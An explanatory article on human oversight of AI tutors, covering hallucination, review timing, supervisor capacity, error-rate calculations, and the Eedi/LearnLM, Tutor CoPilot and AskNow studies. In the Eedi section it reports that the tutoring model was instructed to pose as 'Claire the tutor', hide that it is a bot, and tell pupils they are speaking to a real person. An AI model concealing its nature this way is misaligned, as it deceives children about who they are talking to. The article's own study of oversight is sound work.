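# Human oversight of AI assistants that answer people in real time, in teaching and other work

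## What it means to check an AI assistant while it is answering

Live oversight means checking, correcting or stopping an AI assistant's answers during the conversation. These assistants run on large language models, as ChatGPT and Gemini do, and reply in ordinary language to what people type or say. Many are now used as tutors, and clinics, companies and public bodies have begun to use them with patients and customers. The supervisor is the person responsible for checking the assistant, such as a tutor, teacher or doctor, and the user is the person asking the questions.

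A computing lesson at a German secondary school in December 2025 gives an example of what needs checking. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, recorded 23 children aged 9 to 13 who were learning Scratch, a language in which programs are built from coloured blocks. Each child talked through a headset to a tutor that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and received a live picture of the child's screen. In one dialogue, after a child answered "yes", the tutor confirmed that the blocks were now nested correctly, when they were not. A child who hears this has no reason to look at the blocks again and can move on within seconds, leaving the fault in the program. Across all the lessons, 17.0% of the tutor's 1,170 task-related turns contained a central factual error. The children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23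 said they trusted its answers to always be correct.

Students now commonly ask chatbots for help with schoolwork. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 54% of American teenagers had done so (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*). The figure was 26% in 2024, though the earlier question covered only ChatGPT (The Star, 2026, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*). In China, more than 60% of pupils surveyed in summer 2025 had used AI (Zou, 2026, *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*). Hardman, drawing on the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, puts tutoring and teaching at about 10.2% of some 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 1.8 billion. Staff also use these assistants for their own work. Of the 217 chatbots that Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected from college educators in *EduWild*, 76 served educators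 and other staff, with tasks such as course design. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026) warns that American schools are buying AI tutoring tools faster than evidence about them becomes available.

### Why a wrong answer sounds right and arrives at once

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible piece based on the question and what it has written so far. The program then picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this process compares the answer with facts about the world unless the developer adds a search tool or some other check.

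A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which cannot be worked out from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. They prove this by using the model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from invalid ones, and showing that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly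 twice the classifier's error rate.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues do not blame the piece-by-piece writing itself, since people also speak one word at a time.

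*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a further cause: developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who favour answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which checking software can use. A reader has much less to judge by, because most public chatbots sound confident and eloquent by default even when they hallucinate (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*).

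An editor can check a text between writing and publication, but live use leaves almost no time for this. Many chat services stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it so that users don't have to wait for the full reply. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Streaming API responses*, warns that streaming makes moderation harder because a partial answer is harder to judge. The scores from OpenAI's harm filter arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may have already read most of it. Speech leaves even less time to check. In *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education*, Jacobs and Kiesler (2025) tried a voice tutor with nine ninth-graders in the winter of 2024–25. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which replies after about a third of a second on average. In that study, 28.6% of 416 pieces of feedback were wrong, but the pupils still rated the tutor 5.65 out of 7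 for competence and dependability. Any check made before the user sees the answer adds to the delay between question and reply, which engineers call latency.

### When the check happens

Some checking can happen before the conversation starts, when people test the assistant, write its instructions and vet any material it will hand out. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by Pardos and Bhandari in which experts read hints by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and discarded 25% to 47% of them, depending on the topic. Better instructions also help. Liu and colleagues added prompts to ten teachers' chatbots, including one that told the model to keep its claims within the evidence and check its own reasoning. In a trial with 200 college students playing the intended users, the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3%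 to 2.1%, according to an AI judge that the researchers had calibrated against human labels. But the share in which the chatbot gave the answer away too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

However, preparation cannot reproduce the real conversation. Before the German lessons, one of the researchers tested the Scratch tutor on 24 planted programming errors, speaking into a studio microphone in a quiet room. In turns that concerned an existing error, the tutor overlooked it 15.7% of the time in this test and 61.5% of the time with real children, who answered in a few words, interrupted and thought aloud. Google had also replaced the model with a newer version between the test and the lessons.

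Under approval before release, a supervisor must accept, edit or replace each of the model's drafts before the user sees it. The LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, used this arrangement when Google's LearnLM model tutored pupils in mathematics by text chat. It is the only arrangement in which a person can stop a bad answer from reaching anyone, but the user must wait for the supervisor's review.

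In live watching, answers go straight to the user while a person follows the conversation and can interrupt. The Scratch lessons worked roughly this way. One teacher stayed in the room with six children at a time, restarted the tutor when necessary and asked the children to raise a hand if they had a problem. But the tutor's voice went into the children's headsets, so the teacher could see the screens far more easily than hear the answers, and a child who believed a wrong answer would not know to raise a hand.

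Review afterwards means reading logs or samples of finished conversations. It can be much more thorough than live checking. Jacobs and colleagues transcribed every lesson, compared the tutor's words with the screen recordings and met twelve times between February and June 2026 to code a fifth of the material together. This is how they learned about the missing nesting, but the children had already built their programs in December. Later review improves the system for the next class and, at best, lets a teacher go back to the pupils the system misled.

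### What has gone wrong, and who can notice it

A supervisor, the user or software can check an AI assistant while it is answering, and which of them might catch a fault depends on the kind of fault.

Spotting a false statement takes knowledge of the subject and often of the situation. Whether "The blocks are nested correctly" is true, for example, depends on what is on the user's screen. Only the user is sure to be present for every answer, but users usually ask because they don't know the answer. Stevens Institute of Technology reports an experiment in which learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's errors, although they had a textbook and search engines and could earn a small bonus for reporting. Some users hardly try to check. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a quarter of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork said they had used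 an answer unchanged. Human tutors make mistakes too. The students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reported faults such as marking a correct answer wrong equally often for human and AI tutors, five times each. One human tutor noticed the mistake and reversed the judgement unprompted.

Harmful content, such as threats or encouragement of self-harm, is easier for software to recognise because the harm is usually evident in the words themselves. A guardrail is software that inspects a model's input or output and can block, change or flag it. OpenAI's free moderation model scores text for harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It has no category for falsehood, so it would not catch a tutor that tells a child that seven times eight is 54. OpenAI also notes that the model can flag a refusal just because it discusses the harmful subject. Such false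 alarms, in which the checker marks a sound answer as faulty, are one reason the company recommends using the scores as signals, for instance to send a case to a human reviewer, rather than to block text automatically.

The remaining kind of fault is poor judgement about the person. A message can be true and harmless but still wrong for this pupil at this moment. In the LearnLM trial, this was by far the most common reason for a supervisor to step in. Of 3,617 drafts, the tutors identified none as harmful and five as factually wrong, but they edited or rewrote 926. In 44.3% of those edits, they changed the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil, typically because the model kept asking probing questions after the pupil had got the answer and wanted to leave. Another 19.5% adjusted tone or persona. Liu and colleagues have a separate code for this fault, "ignored learner signal", which covers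 cases such as a student who writes "I still don't get it" and receives the same explanation again. Spotting it takes someone who can read the mood of a conversation, and knowing the pupil helps.

### How many conversations one person can check

Suppose each user writes once every 60 seconds and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to review a draft. Then

number of chats ≤ 60 ÷ 15 = 4.

The 60 seconds are realistic for typed conversation, since users in *EduWild* took a median of 59 seconds to reply. The 15 seconds are an assumption, and a hard question in medicine or mathematics may need far more.

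Four is a ceiling and a poor plan, because it leaves no slack. People do not write at even intervals. When two messages arrive together, one user has to wait, and the supervisor can catch up only in a later idle moment. With two chats, half of every minute is idle. With three, a quarter is. With four there is none, so a delay, once it has arisen, never clears. Queueing theory has a standard estimate for messages that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length:

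average wait before review = review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 15-second reviews the wait is 15 seconds when the supervisor is busy half the time, 45 seconds at three quarters and 135 seconds at nine tenths. The formula assumes a large crowd of independent users. A handful of people who hold their next message until the last reply arrives will slow the flow themselves, which keeps the queue shorter than the formula gives, at the price of a slower conversation for everyone.

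The same calculation applies to watching live if the person is to follow each answer. In the Scratch lessons, the tutor produced about 51 task-related turns per child in about 45 minutes, or one every 53 seconds. Six children together received one about every nine seconds. If each turn took 15 seconds to check, the teacher could have kept up with three of them at most, while doing nothing else.

### How many wrong answers remain

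The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker notices. With it, a second calculation gives the errors that get past the check:

wrong answers left standing = answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If the checker catches 15% of the errors, roughly the rate for learners in the Stevens experiment, 17 remain. If the checker catches 90%, two remain. The formula counts every noticed error as corrected in time, which is reasonable when a person approves answers before release but optimistic when a person watches live. If review happens afterwards, all 20 errors remain uncorrected during the conversation.

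Published error rates vary widely with the task, the model and the medium. The rates below can't be used to rank the systems, because some are measured per draft, some per feedback text and some per spoken turn. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found that 6.99% of 2,389 AI-written feedback texts on statistics exams contained an error.

| Assistant | Error rate | Wrong per 1,000 | Left standing if checker catches 15% | Left standing if checker catches 90% |
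|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM drafts, 2025 (LearnLM Team) | 0.14% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Statistics exam feedback, 2025 (*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*) | 7.0% | 70 | 59 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash voice tutor, December 2025 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 17.0% | 170 | 145 | 17 |
| GPT-4o voice tutor, winter 2024–25 (Jacobs and Kiesler) | 28.6% | 286 | 243 | 29 |

An average error rate does not show which students receive the errors. In the statistics exams, the feedback was wrong for under 3% of the correct student answers but for about 11% of the incorrect ones. The students most likely to receive a false explanation had just shown that they did not know the material, so they were probably also the least likely to notice the error.

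The formula also assumes that the detection rate doesn't depend on the error rate, which may not be true of a human checker. Five factual errors in 3,617 drafts is about one in 720. At 15 seconds a draft, a supervisor would see about one false statement in every three hours of reviewing. Seventeen tutors took part in that trial, so at least twelve saw none of the five. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the tutors found these five when they went back over the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any falsehood they approved unchanged. Someone who has read hundreds of sound drafts in a row may well read the next one less closely. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias.

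Software does not tire, but when errors are rare, most of its flags can be false alarms. Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of wrong answers and also flags 5% of correct ones. If 2% of answers are wrong, it flags 18 wrong answers and 49 correct ones in every thousand, so about one flag in four marks a real error. At LearnLM's error rate, only about one in forty does, and a supervisor who has to look into every flag soon learns to expect a false alarm.

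Better models therefore do not automatically mean that fewer wrong answers reach users. If 2% of responses are wrong and an alert supervisor catches 90% of those, two wrong answers per thousand responses reach users. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors but the supervisor's detection rate falls to 15%, 1.7 per thousand still do.

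## Tutors who approve each message: the Eedi trial and Tutor CoPilot

Hundreds of UK secondary schools use the online platform Eedi in mathematics lessons. For seven weeks in 2025, tutors on Eedi read every message that an AI model drafted for pupils in five of these schools and decided whether to send it. The very low LearnLM error rate in the table above comes from this trial. A later test with some of the same tutors gives a rough idea of how many chats one person can supervise this way.

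### From a wrong answer to an approved reply

Eedi sets short units of multiple-choice questions. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, each matching a particular misconception, so a pupil's wrong choice is good evidence of where their reasoning failed. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* includes an example session with an invented Year 9 pupil, Rose, who has to work out 2*r*² − 4*r* when *r* is −2. The correct answer is 2 × 4 + 8 = 16, but Rose chooses a wrong one.

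Her choice alerts a team of tutors on call during class hours, and one of them takes the session. The platform then randomly assigns that tutor either to write to Rose unaided or to supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with further training for teaching. (Google has since added the same training to its general Gemini models.) In a supervised session, the platform sends LearnLM the question, Rose's answer, the misconception behind it, an explanation of the correct answer, her year group and her predicted quiz score. The model also has standing instructions to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and never give the answer away.

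LearnLM returns a draft. The tutor approves it, edits it or writes a different message before the platform sends anything to Rose. She replies, LearnLM drafts again, and a typical session has about eight turns.

Rose's screen looks the same whether or not LearnLM is involved. When the researchers asked pupils for consent, they told them that tutors might rely on AI support, but LearnLM's instructions are to write as "Claire the tutor" and hide that it is a bot. One sample reply for rude pupils includes the reminder that "you are speaking to a real person", which is a fair description only as long as a person approves each message.

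The trial ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The researchers assigned 91 to receive only pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. They were told to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it as their own.

### What the tutors changed

The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts exactly as LearnLM wrote them, or 76.4% if edits of one or two characters count as approval. Nearly all of those tiny edits removed or swapped an emoji. The sample instructions had asked for "a creative variety of emojis", which partly excuses the model, and changing that line before the lessons began could have saved the tutors this work. Longer edits were usually modest too, with a median of 59 characters changed.

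Pacing, the reason for 44.3% of edits, was harder to fix in advance. When one pupil found the correct answer, LearnLM's draft congratulated the pupil and asked for an explanation of why option A was right. The tutor kept the congratulation but replaced the question with a one-line explanation about multiplying the whole of *p* − 3 by 4. In an interview, another tutor described pupils' reaction to such follow-up questions as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

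LearnLM's instructions were partly responsible here as well. It was supposed to end the session once the pupil had resolved the misconception, but it was also allowed to "dig deeper" in case the pupil was guessing. Pupils can type the right letter without understanding why it is right. Tutors often had a sense of whether a pupil had understood or guessed, and some knew the pupil from earlier sessions. LearnLM received no record of those sessions, so it could not greet a pupil as someone it had helped before, which one tutor liked to do.

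A third of the edits (33.6%) made a message clearer. When a pupil was reading values off a graph, LearnLM drafted a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor changed it to a question about how many students were in the class. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone, sometimes by a single word. One tutor changed "Okay" to "Great" for a pupil who had correctly said that 6 is a factor of 6.

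LearnLM taught in a Socratic style, leading pupils to the answer with questions, and three of the five tutors interviewed said they had also picked up new ways of teaching from its drafts. One used to look for the misconception herself but now asked pupils why they had chosen their answer.

### What the pupils learned

The platform recorded how pupils did after each kind of help. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the researchers' statistical model.

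| Outcome after a first wrong answer | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right at the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

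Pupils were clearly more likely to correct a mistake after either kind of tutoring than after a hint. Some of that gap may exist because pupils who cancelled a tutoring session received a hint instead, and the researchers counted their results with the hint results.

The last row matters most for learning, because the pupil faces a new topic without help. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better there after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with an unaided tutor, which is about 18 more correct answers across the 328 LearnLM sessions in this comparison. The interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly worse result. Supervised LearnLM was probably somewhat better, and the researchers put the probability that it was better at all at 93.6%.

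Eedi announced in a headline that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, which is a stronger claim than this interval supports. A reader commenting on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* pointed out that the two groups' intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is well established, but the interval for the difference itself is also a reason for caution.

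If the advantage is real, it may come from the Socratic questions. Bibi Groot, the Eedi behavioural scientist who co-led the study, suggests in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that the experienced tutors diagnosed a misconception and fixed it as fast as they could, while LearnLM made pupils work out where they had gone wrong. One tutor said the AI gave the feedback she would like to give if she had more time. If the questions explain the advantage, human tutors might get the same gain by asking them. Some had begun to do so during the trial, which would have narrowed the measured difference because the same people taught both kinds of session.

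### Where the error count comes from

The 0.1% error rate leaves out any false statement that a tutor approved unchanged. The paper describes an audit of all 3,617 drafts, but its methods section shows that reviewers searched for errors only in the 926 that tutors had edited or replaced. They counted the other 2,691 as approved unchanged. For each altered draft, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first labelled the apparent reason for the change. Researchers then refined the labels, and two expert tutors went through every pair of original and revised messages.

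The trial counted only the five errors that tutors had already changed during the lesson, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. If they caught 90%, there were five or six errors in total and probably at most one reached a pupil. If they caught half, there were ten and five reached pupils. If they caught only 15%, as the learners in the Stevens experiment did, there were about 33, of which 28 reached pupils, and LearnLM's true error rate was 0.9%. Qualified mathematics teachers surely catch more than 15% of errors in school mathematics, but how much more is a guess. Rereading the 2,691 approved drafts would show how many errors tutors missed, and would take about eleven hours at 15 seconds each. If a random sample of just 300 contained no errors, the error rate among approved drafts would be below about 1% with 95% confidence.

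The five errors are small. In one, LearnLM wrote that the pupil had chosen "Certain" when the pupil had actually chosen "Impossible". In another, it asked about three numbers when there were two, and in a third, it inserted the Chinese word for triangle into an English sentence. The other two misstated a highest common factor and a probability. Most of these errors garble what the pupil had just said or seen, so a tutor with the chat on screen can easily spot them. A plausible but wrong explanation would be harder to notice.

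The count also depends on where the reviewers drew the line between a wrong message and an unclear one. About 311 edits fell under the label "factual or contextual clarity", and the reviewers classed only a handful of drafts as errors. They gave no such count for the messages that tutors wrote themselves, so the 0.1% can't be compared with a human tutor's error rate.

The finding that no draft was harmful deserves more trust, even though it comes from the same 926. An experienced teacher might miss a wrong number but is unlikely to approve a threat or an insult to a child.

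LearnLM's task was also easier than most assistants'. Each prompt contained the correct answer and an explanation of it, and each conversation was about one known misconception. The voice tutor in the German Scratch lessons, which was far less accurate, had to use a live picture of the screen to work out what the child had built. The researchers warn that their result is weak evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where questions rarely have a single checkable answer.

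A small error rate matters more to pupils who use the tutor more. No More Marking gave the example of a pupil who receives 50 messages a lesson, with five lessons a week and 35 weeks a year. At an error rate of 0.14%, that pupil would see about 12 errors a year. Pupils in the trial used LearnLM far less, receiving an average of about 49 drafts each over seven weeks. At that pace, they would see one error in roughly three years, assuming that tutors in the trial caught every error and that the errors were left uncorrected.

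### The missing comparison

No pupil in the trial used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the learning results reflect the combined work of the model and expert tutors, who changed a quarter of its drafts. Another reader of Eedi's newsletter objected that these pupils in effect had two tutors while the comparison group had one. *Research Notes*, a summary by the Stanford University research initiative SCALE, concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The high approval rate makes this plausible for most individual messages, but the quarter that tutors changed included many of the moments when a pupil was about to lose patience. More pupils might have given up without the tutor, and testing this would require another group that used the model unsupervised. The researchers had an ethical reason to leave that group out, since nobody yet knew how often the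 model would go wrong with children.

Google built the model, Eedi runs the platform, and staff of both companies led the study. Google DeepMind's own ethics committee reviewed it. These ties matter less for the learning results than for the error count. Tutors were assigned at random and the platform recorded answers automatically, but people working with the two companies decided what to reread and what to count as an error.

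### How many chats a tutor can supervise

In the survey after the trial, 14 of the 17 tutors chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial could not measure this benefit properly because tutors switched between supervising and ordinary tutoring within the same hour, so the researchers ran an informal test afterwards. Six tutors acted as tutors while six others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. The test stopped when the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left the pupils without activity for more than a minute. Tutors reached an average of 2.3 chats at once when writing their own messages and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM.

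Supervised sessions also lasted longer, 5.1 minutes on average against 3.9. The number of sessions a tutor gets through is

sessions per hour = chats at once × 60 ÷ minutes per session,

which gives 35.4 for tutors alone and 41.2 with LearnLM. A 52% increase in simultaneous chats thus shrinks to a 16% increase in pupils helped. The researchers estimate that the cost per session falls from £0.997 to £0.861. Almost all of this is the tutor's pay, and the model costs less than half a penny.

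Even these figures are optimistic. The hourly figures assume that tutors work all the time at the point where, in the test, they could no longer cope. Queues grow very long as a supervisor's idle time disappears, as the waiting-time formula in the previous section shows. The test also used colleagues playing the part of pupils.

The speed leaves tutors little time to read. If each of the eight turns in a typical session brings one draft, 41.2 sessions an hour mean about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. In that time the tutor must switch to the right chat, read the pupil's message, judge the draft and, one time in four, change it. The researchers did not report how many poor drafts tutors let through at this pace, so the 3.5 figure shows only how many chats a tutor could keep going at once, and a tutor can probably check fewer than that carefully.

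### The follow-up trial and the study in Tes

A larger trial began in spring 2026. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), its public registration, set out a plan for about 1,200 pupils in ten UK schools, with tutoring from 13 April to 21 June. By the time it started, the number was 1,525, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Chance assigns each pupil to one of four groups for the whole trial:

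- pre-written content and practice,
- a supervised AI tutor that knows the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception,
- a supervised AI tutor that also knows the pupil's history on the platform, or
- a human tutor without AI.

This fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. Pupils no longer switch between kinds of tutoring, so the effects can build up. The main outcome is now STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company, which pupils take before and after. The added history might also reduce the edits that tutors made because they had information about a pupil that LearnLM lacked.

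Eedi Labs planned to put 375 pupils in each of the two AI groups and 225 in the human-tutor group, because it gave priority to learning whether the pupil's history helps. Ten weeks may also be too short to show a benefit. An earlier trial of the Eedi platform, with 3,448 pupils, showed a clear benefit after twelve months but not after six. A tutor again reviews every AI message, so the new trial will not show what the AI does without a tutor. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December.

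*AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, published in the British education magazine Tes on 1 December 2026, describes a study with a less favourable result, in which one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. This is almost certainly the study in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published the same day, which found that teaching with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. It is unclear from the published summaries whether anyone checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. The results conflict more directly with the Eedi trial if someone did, but both could be right if nobody did, since a supervisor may supply what the AI lacks.

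A Cambridge experiment, which may be the same one, tested an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy. 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes how students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked through two 20-minute rounds of hard mathematics problems with the AI, a teacher or a web search. The report mentions no human check on the AI. The researchers analysed the answers of 149 students. Those with a teacher solved the most problems, and only 5.8% of them felt stressed afterwards, against 19.2% with the AI and 32% with web search. Students with the AI reported more effort in the second round. The lead researcher thought that teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to it, as the Eedi tutors did in most of their pacing edits.

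Other recent comparisons have had mixed results. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, pupils used Khan Academy's AI tutor directly during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small improvement similar to that from practice on Khan Academy without the AI. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies in November that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review, with the fastest growth in research on AI that pupils use themselves. The field still lacks a trial that gives some pupils a supervised AI tutor and others the same tutor unsupervised.

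### Tutor CoPilot: the tutor asks for help

An AI model can also support a tutor without drafting every message. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that suggests replies only when the tutor presses a button. The pupil chats with a human tutor by text, as on Eedi, and the tutor writes the replies. When a pupil makes a mistake and the tutor wants advice, the tool removes the names from the conversation and sends it to a language model. The tool's prompts are based on how experienced teachers reasoned when the researchers asked them to think aloud about pupils' mistakes. The tutor then sees three suggested replies and can use one, edit it, ask for new ones or choose a different teaching strategy from a longer list.

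The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 with 783 tutors from the company FEV Tutor and more than 1,000 pupils in a school district in the southern United States. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of tutors access to the tool. At the end of a session, pupils could take a short test on its topic. Across the 4,136 sessions analysed, 66% of pupils passed when their tutor had access, compared with 62% when their tutor did not, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

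The gains were largest for tutors whom the company had rated lower, whose pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, and for less experienced tutors, whose pass rate rose from 61% to 68%. With the tool, these tutors matched or beat the better-rated or more experienced tutors who worked without it. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) also concluded from the wider research that AI advice can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

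Tutors used the tool in an estimated 29% of the sessions in which they had access to it. Access raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, averaged over all those sessions, including the ones in which nobody pressed the button. The researchers estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points, so dividing 4 by 14 gives the approximate share of sessions in which tutors used it.

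The tutors' messages changed in ways that could explain the gain. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often than the others, and gave less generic praise such as "good job". But pupils' ratings of their tutors did not change, and neither did the points tutors awarded for participation. The end-of-session test measures only what a pupil can do minutes after the lesson. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise scores on a standard annual test by 0.024 standard deviations, which is very little. The tool might still be worth buying, since it costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

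We can't tell which design is better by comparing Tutor CoPilot's 4-point gain with the 5.5-point gain on Eedi, because the trials used different tests and different kinds of tutors. Eedi's tutors were qualified teachers, while Tutor CoPilot gave the most help to tutors who were still learning the job.

### What each design asks of the tutor

An Eedi supervisor starts with a complete message drafted by the AI. Approving it takes one action and changing it takes several, so when other pupils are waiting there is always a reason to approve. Automation bias is most likely in this setting. One Eedi tutor said she had come to feel disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. Her reaction suggests the drafts were good, but a tutor who feels this way may also question them less.

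Tutor CoPilot shows suggestions only after the tutor has read the pupil's message and decided that help is needed. The tutor then has to compare three suggestions, which makes it harder to accept one without reading it. In interviews, tutors complained that some suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's age and that they had to simplify them, so at least some tutors were reading carefully. However, the tutor still does most of the work in every chat, and the tool cannot help with a mistake that the tutor fails to notice.

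Choosing among three replies protects against falsehood less than it seems to, because all three come from the same model and the same conversation. If the model misunderstands the pupil's mistake, all three may be based on that misunderstanding. The tutors who gain most from the tool are probably the least able to notice such an error. Some tutors valued it for explaining topics such as the difference between the mean and the median, and a tutor who needs that explanation may not recognise a wrong one. Wang and colleagues' four research questions cover learning, differences between tutors, the language tutors used and their opinions of the tool, but not the accuracy of its suggestions. Experiments that deliberately plant errors, covered in a later section, come closer to measuring how well people catch them.

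Responsibility is clearest in Tutor CoPilot, where the tutor remains the author of the conversation and the AI gives advice. On Eedi, the tutors formally took "ultimate responsibility" for every interaction. That is reasonable if a tutor has time to read each draft and can slow down. At one draft every 11 seconds, the tutor would be responsible for messages that nobody could have checked thoroughly, and whoever set the number of chats would be at least partly to blame for any error. Doctors who sign off AI-written medical advice face the same problem with higher stakes.

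Eedi plans to stop having tutors approve each message. Groot says the AI would run by itself and the software would alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track, because human tutors cannot talk to thousands of pupils at once. In an article carried by KION, an American broadcaster, she says a person should step in when, for example, a pupil is "derailing the conversation" or has a misconception too persistent for the AI to handle. The British government also wants AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils, and Schools Week reports that it is unclear how involved human teachers and tutors will be.

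The first trial gives only limited support for such a change. It suggests that an expert would leave most drafts unchanged, and a moderator who no longer has to approve those could help many more pupils. But the alert software may miss a pupil who quietly loses interest or who accepts a false statement and moves on. Eedi could test this by running the software over the 926 drafts that tutors changed and counting how many it flags.

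## One teacher and a whole class: AI answers during lectures and lessons

A lecturer with a hundred students cannot approve every message the way the Eedi tutors did. In a class, the AI's answers usually go straight to the students, so the teacher needs another way to keep track of them. AskNow, for lectures, and ClassAid, for programming exercises, try to provide one. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer models have since surpassed.

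### AskNow: questions during a lecture

For *AskNow*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 students and 12 instructors at an American university. Many of the students kept questions to themselves in large lectures because they feared looking stupid or didn't want to interrupt. The researchers then built AskNow, which lets students type a question on a phone or laptop and get an AI answer while the lecture continues.

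A question such as "What did the instructor just explain?" makes sense only to someone who has heard the lecture. AskNow therefore sends the lecturer's voice to a speech-recognition service, which transcribes it live. The server cuts the text into 30-second pieces, a length the researchers chose by trial and error because shorter pieces split ideas and longer ones slowed the answers. When a student asks something, the server sends GPT-4o the question, the newest pieces, the lecture's title and subject, and the lecturer's name. The model has instructions to consult the transcript first, and to describe what the transcript covers before falling back on its own knowledge.

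GPT-4o is not given the slides, and any mistake in the speech recognition carries over into its answers. In one lecture, the software transcribed "crowdsourcing" as "cross sourcing", and AskNow misinterpreted the lecturer until it had received more of the lecture.

The lecturer's screen has four views: the newest questions, questions grouped by topic, the five most common topics, and questions that students have passed on to the lecturer. The software groups questions by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and putting similar lists together. The four views show a lecturer what confuses the class, but they leave out the AI's answers, which one instructor in the early interviews had asked for a chance to look at.

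In AskNow, a student who is unhappy with the AI's reply can press "Send to Instructor for Answer". This is the only way a doubtful answer can reach the lecturer during class, and it works only if the student has doubts. One student had noticed no wrong answers, "so I'm assuming that it was right". In the published screenshot, questions sent to the instructor also show the student's name, which may put off the shy students for whom AskNow was partly designed.

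The trial covered two lectures in each of three computer science courses, and 117 students completed it. In all three courses, students reported clearing up confusion faster. Some also reported better understanding and memory of the lectures, but these gains were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The study did not measure learning directly or include a comparison class without AskNow.

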